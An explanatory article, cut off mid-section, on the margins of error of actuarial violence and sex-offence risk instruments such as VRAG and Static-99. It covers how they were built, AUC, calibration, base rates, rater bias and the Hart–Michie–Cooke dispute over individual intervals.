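# Using risk scores with wide error margins in high-stakes decisions

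## What is a statistical risk score, and what does its margin of error describe?

A statistical risk score uses the recorded outcomes of earlier, similar cases to estimate how likely an event is. Insurers use such scores to price policies, doctors to judge a patient's prognosis, and courts, prisons and parole boards to judge whether a person is likely to reoffend. AI developers face a related problem when they try to quantify how dangerous a model's abilities are. In all of these settings the number has a margin of error, but people use that phrase to mean several different things.

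Much of the argument about those margins has been in forensic psychology, over actuarial risk instruments. Each instrument is a fixed set of weighted items whose total converts into an estimated probability, based on outcomes that researchers recorded in an earlier group. Two of the best known are the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), for violence in general, and Static-99, for sexual offending.

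### How researchers build an actuarial instrument

The developers of the VRAG began with a group of people whose later history they could look up. Harris, Rice and Quinsey (1993), in *Violent recidivism of mentally disordered offenders*, used the records of 618 men who had faced serious criminal charges, about half of them former patients of a maximum-security psychiatric institution in Ontario. The follow-up lasted 6.8 years on average, according to Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues (2014), in *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, and any new charge or conviction for a violent offence, sexual offences included, counted as reoffending. By that standard 192 men, or 31%, reoffended. (The 192 comes from Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, who print the size of the group as 608; other accounts give 618.)

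The researchers then looked for characteristics of the men that were associated with later violence. They compared the reoffending rate among the men who had each characteristic with the rate in the whole group, and assigned points according to the gap, positive if the rate was above average and negative if it was below. They kept twelve items. The State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, a scoring form for people newly admitted to state care, shows the weights. A man who lived with both parents until he was 16 gets −2, and one who did not gets +3. Severe trouble in elementary school adds 5, and being 39 or over at the time of the offence subtracts 5. The item with the most weight is the Psychopathy Checklist, a clinician's rating of traits such as callousness and lack of remorse, which can add 12.

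The weights only summarise which facts were associated with reoffending in this group. Nobody derived them from a theory of what causes violence or from the gravity of the crime, so some look odd. A diagnosis of schizophrenia lowers the total by 3, and a man gets −2 if his victim died but +2 if the victim had slight injuries or none.

Totals can run from −24 to +38. The developers divided this range into nine categories and reported what share of the men in each had reoffended.

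| VRAG category | Total score | Men in the original group | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22 or less | 11 | 0% |
| 2 | −21 to −15 | 71 | 8% |
| 3 | −14 to −8 | 101 | 12% |
| 4 | −7 to −1 | 111 | 17% |
| 5 | 0 to 6 | 116 | 35% |
| 6 | 7 to 13 | 96 | 44% |
| 7 | 14 to 20 | 74 | 55% |
| 8 | 21 to 27 | 29 | 76% |
| 9 | 28 or more | 9 | 100% |

(Rossegger and colleagues read these as seven-year rates, while Imrey and Dawid describe a follow-up of up to ten years.)

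An assessor using the VRAG on a new man adds up his points, finds his category and reads off the rate. A total of 23 puts him in category 8, so his estimated probability of reoffending is 76%. Skeem and Monahan, in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, divide risk assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining them, and producing the final estimate. The VRAG has fixed rules for all four. Its developers advise clinicians to use the result in place of their own judgement and not to adjust it.

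Static-99 was developed differently. Hanson and Thornton (1999), in *Static 99*, merged two existing short scales. The ten items are mostly facts that an assessor can find in a file, such as whether the man is under 25, whether he ever married, how many earlier sex offences he has (worth up to 3 points), and whether any victim was male, a stranger or unrelated to him. Hanson and Thornton tested the scale on four samples from Canada and the UK and estimated reoffending rates from three of them, 1,086 men in all. Because average follow-up ranged from 4 to 23 years across the samples, they used survival analysis, which estimates each year's chance of reoffending among those who have not yet done so and combines the yearly figures into a cumulative rate. Over 15 years, the estimated share with a new sexual offence was 19% at a score of 3, 36% at a score of 4, and 52% at 6 or more. A probability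 of reoffending means little without a stated period, since the estimate for that top group was 39% over five years rather than 52%.

A risk score also needs a definition of the event it predicts. *Prospective Replication of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide in Predicting Violent Recidivism* (Harris, Rice and Cormier, 2002) describes the VRAG as estimating the probability that police will arrest and charge a man with a new violent offence. The Static-99 rates count convictions. Many sex offences never come to light, and Hanson and Thornton warn that the recorded rates are probably well below the real ones. They label the scores from "low" to "high" but add that the labels reflect no absolute standard. How high a probability must be to justify action is a separate question.

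Both instruments have revised versions. The revised VRAG, which also has 12 items, dates from 2013, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide Revised (VRAG-R)*. According to *Static 99R*, a page by the Chief Probation Officers of California, Static-99 became Static-99R in 2012 with the addition of a new age item, and the scale is the most widely used of its kind in the world.

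### Measures of accuracy

The base rate is the share of a population in which the outcome occurs. It was 31% in the VRAG group, and 26% for sexual reoffending over 15 years in the Static-99 group. A score is useful only if it predicts the outcome better than assigning everyone the base rate would.

Suppose a parole board flags every man with a VRAG total of 14 or more, the range the Tennessee form labels "High". The published category rates imply the following counts for the original group.

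| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (14 or more) | 72 | 40 | 112 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 386 | 506 |
| Total | 192 | 426 | 618 |

The positive predictive value is the share of people flagged as high risk who go on to have the outcome. Here it is 72 out of 112, or 64%, which is about twice the base rate. The other 40 flagged men did not reoffend, and 120 of the 192 men who did reoffend scored below the high-risk cutoff.

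Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. The flag in the table marks 37.5% of the reoffenders and 9.4% of the others. At the same rates, in a population of 1,000 where only 18% reoffend, it would mark about 68 reoffenders and 77 others. The positive predictive value would drop to 47%, although the instrument would separate the two groups exactly as well as before.

That ability to separate is called discrimination. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Hanson and Thornton found an AUC of 0.71 for Static-99 and sexual reoffending, so a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about seven times in ten.

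Calibration is agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies. Skeem and Monahan's example of good calibration is weather forecasting, where it rains on about 70% of the days for which meteorologists forecast a 70% chance of rain. An instrument can discriminate well and still have poor calibration. If someone halved every percentage in the VRAG table, the ranking of the men, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same, but every non-zero probability would be wrong by a factor of two. The halved table would still be good enough for someone who only needs to know which prisoners to see first, but not for a court that wants to know whether a man's risk exceeds 50%.

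### Four kinds of error

**Sampling error in a group's rate.** Of the 29 men in category 8, 22 reoffended. Another 29 men with the same scores might have included 19 reoffenders, or 25. A confidence interval describes this uncertainty. It is a range produced by a method that captures the true value of a population quantity in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Here, that quantity is the long-run reoffending rate among all the men whom assessors would place in category 8.

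For a proportion, a standard method is the one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With an observed proportion $\hat p$ among $n$ people, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For category 8, $\hat p$ is 0.76 and $n$ is 29. The first part of the numerator comes to 0.76 + 0.066 = 0.826. The square root comes to 0.0862, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.169. The denominator is 1.132. The lower limit is therefore (0.826 − 0.169) / 1.132 = 0.58 and the upper limit (0.826 + 0.169) / 1.132 = 0.88. The data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 88%.

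The terms in $z^2$ matter most in small groups and at extreme proportions. For example, all nine men in category 9 reoffended, so the simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would give 100% with no margin of error. Wilson's formula gives 70% to 100%, which is much more believable for a group of nine.

The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving its width takes about four times as many people. If the same 76% were found among four times as many men (116), the interval would run from 67% to 83%, about half as wide. With 464 men, it would run from 72% to 80%. Estimates for extreme scores stay imprecise because few people have those scores.

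Sampling error probably also explains why, in the Static-99 table, men with a score of 0 had a higher 15-year rate (13%) than men with a score of 1 (7%). An additional risk factor is unlikely to make a man safer. The groups had 107 and 150 men respectively, and if we treat the rates as simple proportions, their Wilson intervals (8% to 21% and 4% to 12%) overlap.

A person's score can contain measurement error because two assessors may read the same file differently, or the file may contain contradictions. Raters using the Tennessee form are supposed to record both the highest and the lowest total that the evidence allows when the data are inconsistent. Small disagreements can have large effects. On the VRAG, a Psychopathy Checklist score of 34 adds 4 points, and a score of 35 adds 12. For a man whose other eleven items add up to 12, one more point on the checklist raises his total from 16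 to 24, which moves him from category 7 to category 8 and raises his estimated probability from 55% to 76%.

The standard error of measurement is the typical spread of a person's scores if the same test were repeated. It equals the standard deviation of scores in the group times the square root of one minus the test's reliability, where a reliability of 1 means perfect repeatability. Rossegger and colleagues assessed 206 men in Zurich, whose scores had a standard deviation of 11.7 points. With an illustrative reliability of 0.90, the standard error of measurement would be 3.7 points, about half the width of a middle category.

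Imrey and Dawid point out that raters made such mistakes in the development samples too. So the 76% is already the rate among men whom fallible raters placed in category 8. Widening its margin further for scoring error would count the same error twice, unless raters in the field are less careful than the researchers were.

**The unpredictability of a yes-or-no outcome.** Imrey and Dawid give the example of a coin flip, which nobody can predict even though everyone knows that the chance of tails is 50%. A prediction interval describes this kind of uncertainty by giving a range for an observation yet to be made. Suppose that the heights of men in some town have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. Measuring 100 men gives a 95% confidence interval for the average height that extends about 1.4 centimetres either way, and measuring 400 narrows it to about 0.7. The 95% prediction interval for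 the next man's height extends about 14 centimetres either way in both cases, because measuring more men does not make their heights vary less.

A person either reoffends or does not. Even if the true rate in category 8 were known to be exactly 76%, a 95% prediction for the next man would have to include both outcomes. Some critics have concluded that estimates for individuals are meaningless, but defenders of the instruments dispute this.

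**Applying the score to a different population can add error.** The developers chose the VRAG's items and weights because they fitted data on 618 men in Ontario. Some of that fit may be peculiar to those men, and other places have different base rates, police forces and courts. A confidence interval calculated from the original data does not account for either problem, however large the group. The remedy is external validation, which means scoring new people elsewhere and tracking their outcomes.

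Rossegger and colleagues did this with their 206 men, all violent or sexual offenders, over seven years. The VRAG ranked the men reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.72, but its probabilities were mostly too high. In category 6, where the published rate is 44%, 8 of 43 men (19%) reoffended, with a 95% credible interval (a Bayesian counterpart of the confidence interval) of 9% to 32%. The published rate lay outside the interval in five of the nine categories. In category 8, four of the eight men reoffended against a published rate of 76%, but with so few men the interval still included the published rate, so chance could explain the difference. Part of the gap may come from record-keeping, since Swiss criminal records show a charge only while the investigation is open.

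Developers try to limit this kind of error by stating who a score is for. Phenix, Hanson and Thornton (2000) restrict Static-99 to adult men with a conviction for a sexual offence against a child or a non-consenting adult, and do not recommend it for adolescents or women. Raters using the Tennessee form may not assign women a VRAG risk category.

### The reference class problem

A restriction of that kind rules out some comparison groups but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones is right. Any person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the one an assessor takes the probability from is called the reference class. A man with a VRAG total of 23 belongs to category 8, with a rate of 76%. He also belongs to the whole group of 618, with a rate of 31%, and perhaps to the men over 50 with a total of 23, or to the men over 50 with that total who have since had a stroke, for whom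 nobody has published a rate. A narrower class takes in more of what is known about him, but each added condition leaves fewer people to count, so sampling error grows. A class defined by everything about the man would contain only him, and his outcome isn't yet known. Imrey and Dawid therefore call the output of these instruments an "individualized" risk rather than an individual one. It is the rate in a group of people who resemble the man in the respects the instrument measures, and their own risks may still differ a good deal.

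## How accurate and repeatable are the scores in use?

A risk score has to work on people its developers never studied. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, pooled the evidence on this for the nine most widely used instruments, including the VRAG and Static-99. Their meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) covered 73 samples from 13 countries, with 24,847 people according to the text and 24,827 according to the title. About 24% of them offended over an average of four years.

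The researchers left out the studies in which developers had built the actuarial instruments, because a score tends to look more accurate on the data used to build it. Published papers often lacked the counts of right and wrong classifications, so the team asked the original investigators for data from 174 studies and got usable data for 52. The samples for which they could not get data had shown slightly weaker effects.

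Four of the nine instruments use structured professional judgement, in which the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then decides whether the person's risk is low, moderate or high. Fazel and colleagues counted a moderate or high rating as a prediction that the person would offend. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the instrument flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the instrument does not flag.

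| | Violence | Sexual offending | Any offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Median AUC | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 88% | 41% |
| Specificity | 36% | 34% | 80% |
| Median positive predictive value | 41% | 23% | 52% |
| Median negative predictive value | 91% | 93% | 76% |
| Median number needed to detain | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who commit no later offence. The number needed to detain is how many flagged people an authority would have to lock up to prevent one offence. It is roughly one divided by the positive predictive value.

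The 91% for violence is less impressive than it looks because the instruments cleared few people. In the median violence sample, 32% of people became violent. Applied to 1,000 such people, the pooled sensitivity and specificity imply that the instruments would flag about 730 and clear about 270. They would miss only 26 of the 320 who became violent, but they would also flag 435 of the 680 who did not. A low rating is therefore quite informative, since it lowers the estimated chance of violence from 32% to about 10%. A moderate or high rating raises it only to about 40%.

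Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using the instruments alone to decide detention, sentence or release. They also noted that the AUCs were similar to those of established scores for heart disease, though a wrong prediction from these instruments can keep someone in prison.

### The effect of the base rate

The positive predictive values in the table belong to samples in which violence was common. For any other population, they follow from the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate $p$:

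$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

If an instrument has a sensitivity and a specificity of 70% each, and 10% of 1,000 people will have the outcome, it flags 70 of the 100 who will and 270 of the 900 who won't. Of the 340 people flagged, 70 will have the outcome, a positive predictive value of 21%. If the base rate is 1%, it flags 7 of the 10 who will and 297 of the 990 who won't, and the positive predictive value is 7 out of 304, or about 2%.

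| Base rate | Flagged, with outcome | Flagged, without outcome | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 210 | 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 70 | 270 | 21% | 95% |
| 1% | 7 | 297 | 2% | 99.6% |

If the scores of the two groups follow normal curves of equal spread, this hypothetical instrument has an AUC of 0.77, which is above the median for real instruments in the 2012 review. To reach a positive predictive value of 50% at a base rate of 1%, with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of 99.3%. For rare outcomes such as suicide, nearly all the people flagged will be false alarms. The high negative predictive value in the bottom row is not impressive, since clearing everyone would give 99%.

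An instrument with a low positive predictive value is not necessarily bad. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, gives the example of an airport metal detector that sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones. If one passenger in a thousand carries a weapon, 99% of the alarms are false. People tolerate this because a false alarm only delays the passenger briefly.

Mossman's other example is less favorable to risk scores. He imagines a violence score with an AUC of 0.83, higher than real scores usually achieve on new people, and applies it to 320 psychiatric inpatients, a quarter of whom will be seriously violent. If the hospital wants a high-risk group in which 75% will be violent and a low-risk group in which only 4% will, the score can place 36 patients in the first group and 96 in the second. The other 188 patients, 59% of the total, have a 26% risk of violence,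 almost the same as the 25% rate the staff knew before using the score.

### Reviews and validations from 2025 and 2026

More than a decade of further work has barely changed the AUCs. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies of the revised VRAG, with 3,932 people, and found an AUC of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.75) for violent reoffending, including sexual offences. It compares this with a pooled AUC of 0.69 for the original VRAG, from *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023).

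The newer review gives more detail on where the instrument fails. For sexual reoffending, the pooled AUC was only 0.65, and in three studies confined to people with sexual offences it ranged from 0.56 to 0.63. This is a problem because the developers recommend the VRAG-R as the replacement for their separate sex-offender scale. Two studies tested whether the VRAG-R predicted violence inside a hospital, and neither found that it did.

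Au and colleagues rated all 15 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers analysed and reported their data. Only two studies reported a formal test of calibration. Almost all of this evidence is therefore about discrimination, and a court that relies on the percentage is relying on calibration, which has been tested less.

Most participants were white men, only one study looked solely at women, and none came from the United States. It is unclear how much this matters for accuracy. Fazel and colleagues found no sign that accuracy varied with sex, ethnicity or age, though they had few women in their data. An earlier review of 25,980 people, which Au and colleagues cite, found better prediction in groups that resembled the original samples. (Whether errors fall equally on different racial groups is a separate question from overall accuracy.)

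In *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026) tested FoVOx, a 12-item online tool that estimates the risk of a violent offence after discharge from forensic psychiatric care in Sweden. The tool's AUC was 0.77 in its development data. Among 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023, it was 0.69 over one year and 0.71 over two. The predicted probabilities were fairly well calibrated, though somewhat too high for the highest-risk patients at one year and slightly too low overall at two.

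With a cutoff of 5% risk over two years, FoVOx had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 35%, nearly the same trade-off as in the 2012 meta-analysis. With a cutoff of 20%, specificity rose to 93%, but the tool identified only 22% of the patients who reoffended. Sivak and colleagues then built a second version that added information such as whether the patient takes the antipsychotic clozapine, and its AUC was again 0.77. So far they have tested that version only on the patients whose data they used to build it. Given the first version's history, it seems sensible to wait for results from new patients.

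### Comparison with professional judgement

Defenders of the instruments can accept most of these numbers. They argue that a court or hospital that stops using the score will still have to predict, and will rely on somebody's unaided opinion instead. They would therefore judge the score by whether it predicts better than that opinion.

For a long time, the standard view was that unaided clinical opinion predicted violence very poorly. John Monahan concluded in 1981 that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one of three predictions, and Justice Blackmun repeated the point in a US Supreme Court dissent two years later. Mossman showed that this figure was largely a product of low base rates. In one of the studies behind it, 35% of the 49 people whom clinicians thought dangerous became violent, or about one in three, but only 11% of the whole group did. The clinicians had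 therefore picked out people with about three times the average risk.

Mossman converted the old studies' results into AUCs. In four studies of long-term clinical predictions, the AUCs ranged from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.82, with an average of 0.67. The average was 0.72 for predictions over months and 0.69 for predictions over days. He compared these with an AUC of 0.77 for a statistical formula from two of the VRAG's developers.

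The gap of 0.10 probably overstates the formula's advantage over the clinicians. It would mean that the formula ranks ten more pairs in every hundred correctly. Au and colleagues report that the VRAG's AUC averaged 0.72 when other researchers tested it on new people, which would halve the gap. The clinicians' average is also very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.07, and the two sets of figures describe different people.

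Studies that directly compare risk instruments with unstructured judgement avoid the last problem. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 such studies, containing 45,673 risk judgements. The instruments' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement, and the result held after the researchers allowed for risk of bias and differences in setting. This answers a doubt about the quality of the evidence for the instruments, which had prompted an earlier review of reviews, *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*.

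So the defenders are right that the scores do better, though "significantly better" may mean only a modest improvement. It is less clear that this improvement requires fixed weights. Fazel and colleagues found that actuarial instruments did no better than structured professional judgement. *The accuracy of recidivism risk assessments for sexual offenders* (2007), a meta-analysis limited to that group, found structured judgement more accurate than unaided opinion but less accurate than actuarial scores, with results that varied from study to study.

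### Agreement between raters

Fixed rules should at least mean that two assessors reach the same total. In practice they only come close, and a high reliability coefficient can hide how often they differ. With the Zurich sample's standard deviation of 11.7 points and a reliability between raters of 0.90, again only an illustration, the difference between two raters' totals has a standard deviation of

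$$11.7 \times \sqrt{2 \times (1 - 0.90)} = 5.2 \text{ points.}$$

The middle VRAG categories are seven points wide. If the differences between two raters' scores follow a normal curve, the raters would put roughly half of the men in different categories, usually neighbouring ones.

Researchers can train their raters together and give them no stake in the result, but experts in court work for the prosecution or the defence. If opposing experts' scores differ, that may be because lawyers choose experts who already tend to give scores that favour their side. Comparing real testimony therefore can't show whether being hired changes how experts score.

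Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), separated the two explanations with an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and misled them about which side had hired them. According to Popular Science's *Researchers Expose Troubling Bias In Forensic Psychology* (2013), the four files came from real cases, and the researchers told half of the experts that they were working for the defence. The experts scored each offender on the Psychopathy Checklist and Static-99R. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence.

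*Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a blog post on the experiment, reports that the bias was stronger on the Psychopathy Checklist than on Static-99R. The Checklist requires raters to decide whether someone is, for example, "glib". On Static-99R, the difference reached statistical significance in only one of the four cases. This pattern is expected if partisanship works through items that leave room for interpretation, and it is a reason to prefer scores made up of facts from a file.

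But the checklist carries more weight than any other item in the original VRAG, so an expert's loyalty can affect a VRAG total as well. The VRAG-R uses only the part of the checklist that mostly records past antisocial behaviour. The developers made this change to simplify scoring, and it may also leave less room for bias.

### Disagreement between instruments

Even if every rater agreed, the choice of instrument could still change the answer. Skeem and Monahan describe a meta-analysis of 28 studies in which nine instruments had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71. Yang, Wong and Coid, who conducted it, called the instruments "interchangeable". Skeem and Monahan also describe an experiment in which Kroner, Mills and Morgan made four new instruments by drawing items at random from four established ones. The new instruments predicted offending as well as the originals, apparently because most of the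 items measure the same few things, such as criminal history and substance abuse.

Two instruments can be interchangeable on average but not for one person, because they can rank equally many pairs of people correctly and get different pairs wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores on two instruments have a correlation of 0.7 and follow normal curves. Only a little over half of the people in the top fifth on one instrument would also be in the top fifth on the other. If a prison reserves some restriction for the riskiest fifth, whether many inmates face it depends on which instrument the prison uses.

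Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook*, give the current tables for Static-99R and a related scale, Static-2002R. A man who scores 6 on Static-99R is at "well above average" risk, with an estimated 17.6% chance of a new sexual offence within five years. If the same man scored 4 on Static-2002R, he would be at "average" risk, with an estimated 9.7% chance. Helmus and colleagues say that using both scales may be worthwhile for high-stakes decisions such as indefinite confinement. They think some kind of average is probably the best way to combine the two probabilities, but say nobody has tested this.

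### Changes in the Static-99R norms

Even when evaluators agree on a person's score on an instrument, the probability attached to that score depends on which edition of the table they use. Helmus, Thornton and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders*, explain one reason Static-99 was revised. Offending declines with age, and most offenders in the original samples were well under 50, so the scale overestimated the risk of older men. Using data on 8,390 offenders from 24 samples, the developers gave age new weights. This improved the ranking of offenders only slightly, but made the probabilities substantially more accurate for older men.

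The estimates for the top scores are now much lower. In the original table, men with 6 or more points had a 39% chance of a new sexual offence within five years. The 2021 workbook gives a separate rate for each score, and the average for the same range, weighted by how common each score is, is about 23%. Part of the difference arises because the new age item changes which men score 6 or more. Still, an expert who used the original table and testified to 39% would have been following the instructions.

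The workbook also has two sets of rates, one from "routine" samples (roughly everyone in a correctional system) and the other from groups that authorities had already selected as high in risk or need.

| Static-99R score | Routine, 5 years (95% interval) | High risk/need, 5 years (95% interval) | Routine, 20 years | High risk/need, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% (4.0–5.2) | 11.3% (8.6–14.6) | 8.9% | 22.3% |
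| 4 | 9.2% (8.4–10.1) | 17.3% (14.5–20.5) | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| 6 | 17.6% (15.8–19.6) | 25.7% (21.5–30.3) | 31.2% | 44.5% |
| 8 | 31.0% (27.0–35.4) | 36.3% (28.8–44.5) | 50.3% | 58.0% |

At scores of 2, 4 and 6, the five-year intervals in the two columns do not overlap. Each interval accounts only for sampling error within one set of norms, not for the possibility that the man belongs in the other set. The problem is worst for low and moderate scores. *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?* found no meaningful difference between the two types of sample at high scores.

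The high-risk column has also changed with the data behind it. *The 2015 static-99r* (Elwood, Kelley and Mund, 2017) points out that when the developers dropped one large sample, from Bridgewater in Massachusetts, the group shrank so much that the confidence intervals widened. All of these rates apply to a man on the day of his release. According to the 2021 workbook, his risk falls with every year he spends in the community without a new sexual offence, though his score stays the same, and a conviction for some other crime sets back that decline by 3.3 years.

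Local figures can help an evaluator choose between the columns. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences*, a summary of the 2021 update, recommends taking the local base rate into account wherever one is available. In practice, the choice seems to depend partly on which side the evaluator usually works for. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 experts in sexually violent predator cases, in which US courts decide whether to confine a man after his sentence ends. The survey found little consensus about how to report Static-99R results, and experts who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour practices that convey the lowest risk, such as quoting the routine rates. For a man with 6 points, using the routine rates lowers the five-year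 estimate from 25.7% to 17.6%.

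## Does an estimate for one person have its own margin of error?

Even when evaluators agree on the instrument, the score and the table, they still have to apply a group's rate to one man. The interval printed beside that rate describes everyone with the same score. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke used a mistaken calculation to argue that the estimate for the man himself has a separate margin of error, so wide that it makes the estimate "virtually meaningless". Statisticians, psychologists and a psychiatrist have explained the error in several ways. Many practitioners still accepted the argument, and some of the worries behind it are sound.

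### The argument of Hart, Michie and Cooke

Hart, Michie and Cooke considered an evaluator who uses a test to assess Jones. In the test's sample, 52% of the people in Jones's category became violent, so the evaluator concludes that his risk is similar to theirs. This depends on how well the sample's 52% reflects the true rate for the category, which a confidence interval describes. But they thought there was also an error about Jones himself, who will either be violent or not, and that this error must be much larger than the error about the group. They compared it to an opinion poll. If 54% of 500 voters intend to vote for Smith, a forecaster can be reasonably confident that Smith will win, but not that a voter picked at random will vote for him.

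Few people would dispute the comparison. The trouble began when they put a number on the error about Jones.

The group error was calculated using Wilson's formula with the actual number of people in each category. The 95% intervals for the VRAG were 13 to 30 percentage points wide, averaging about 20. For Static-99, which had more people in most categories, the average width was about 13 points.

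They thought logistic regression or survival analysis would be best for estimating the margin of error for an individual, but said the developers had not built either instrument in a way that allowed this. They improvised by using Wilson's formula again, keeping each category's rate and setting $n$ to 1. The resulting intervals averaged about 85 points for the VRAG and 86 for Static-99.

| Category | People | Share who reoffended | Group interval | "Individual" interval |
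|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRAG 1 | 11 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| VRAG 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| VRAG 7 | 74 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |
| VRAG 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |
| Static-99, score 1 | 150 | 7% | 4–12% | 0–82% |
| Static-99, score 6 or more | 129 | 52% | 43–60% | 6–95% |

They took the last column to describe one man's probability of reoffending. On their reading, we could be 95% certain that a man in VRAG category 7 has a probability of reoffending between 7% and 96%. Since every category's individual interval overlapped with every other's, they concluded that neither instrument could distinguish one man's risk from another's. They advised professionals to be extremely cautious with the instruments and perhaps to avoid them, except for low-stakes matters such as how often a patient should attend appointments.

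(Hart, Michie and Cooke call the VRAG figures ten-year rates. They are almost certainly seven-year rates, as Rossegger and colleagues assumed. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, gives the same period and cites the page of the developers' 1998 book. The period doesn't affect the intervals, which depend only on the counts.)

### Setting n to 1

Hart, Michie and Cooke illustrated their procedure with a card game, which is also a good test of it. A dealer deals one card from an ordinary deck, and the player wins unless it is a diamond. If the player wins 75% of 10,000 deals, the 95% interval for his chance of winning is 74% to 76%. With 100 deals it is 66% to 82%. For a single deal, they set $n$ to 1 and got 12% to 99%. They wrote that the simplest interpretation is that the player can't be highly confident of winning or of losing.

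The player can't be confident of winning, but he knows his chance is exactly 75%, because 39 of the 52 cards are not diamonds. A correct interval for that probability would have no width, but the formula gives one that is 87 percentage points wide. So the width can't measure uncertainty about the probability, although Hart, Michie and Cooke interpreted it that way when they applied the same calculation to offenders.

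The width also has almost nothing to do with the instrument. With $n = 1$, the distance between Wilson's two limits is

$$\frac{2z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}}{1 + z^2}$$

With $z = 1.96$, the interval is 79 points wide if the category's rate is 0% or 100%, 89 points wide if the rate is 50%, and in between for other rates. Any two individual intervals would therefore overlap, whatever the data on violence showed. Suppose a perfect instrument were tried on a million people, and nobody in its low category reoffended while everybody in its high category did. The individual intervals would still be 0% to 79% and 21% to 100%, which overlap by 58 points, so even this instrument would fail the test.

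Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, objected that the substitution makes no sense. The 55% for category 7 came from 74 men, of whom 41 reoffended. Setting $n$ to 1 while keeping the 55% treats it as the reoffending rate observed in one man, which could only be 0% or 100%. Imrey and Dawid call such inputs "fictitious". They add that Wilson's formula is unreliable for a single person even with a real observation. If a man's true risk is 20%, there is an 80% chance that he will not reoffend, in which case the formula gives an interval of 0% to 79%, which contains the true value. If he does reoffend, the formula gives 21% to 100%, which excludes it, so the supposed 95% interval is right only 80% of the time.

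Hart, Michie and Cooke admitted "conceptual and statistical problems" with the procedure but said the developers' methods had left them no proper alternative. They also maintained that their question still needed an answer. They argued that a group's interval could serve for an individual only if the instruments sorted people into truly distinct natural classes, and that even the developers don't believe the instruments do this.

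The VRAG's developers thought the critics had chosen the wrong statistic. In *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?*, Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2008) recommended the standard error of measurement instead. They calculated a less than 5% chance that a VRAG score puts someone more than one category away from where he belongs. The reply is weak because it addresses whether a man belongs in category 7, while the critics had asked how likely a man in that category is to be violent. An error of one category can also change the estimate substantially.

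Their other, stronger point is that the scores had predicted violence in more than 40 evaluations of the VRAG and its sister scale for sex offenders, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries. An argument about intervals can't undo those results. (The results are better evidence for the ranking than for the percentages, as the Zurich study showed.) Hart, Michie and Cooke replied that statistical prediction beat clinical judgement in only about 45% of the studies in a well-known review by Grove and Meehl, which they considered a poor basis for a high-stakes bet on one case. But the other 55% included ties, so the figure isn't evidence that a court would do better without the instrument.

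### The versions that used logistic regression

Cooke and Michie then tried to replace the improvised procedure with a standard one. Their data, as Imrey and Dawid describe them, were the Psychopathy Checklist scores of 255 offenders and a record of whether each had gone back to prison for a violent offence. They used logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of reoffending as a straight-line function of the score $x$. To get an interval for one person, they borrowed a formula from ordinary linear regression:

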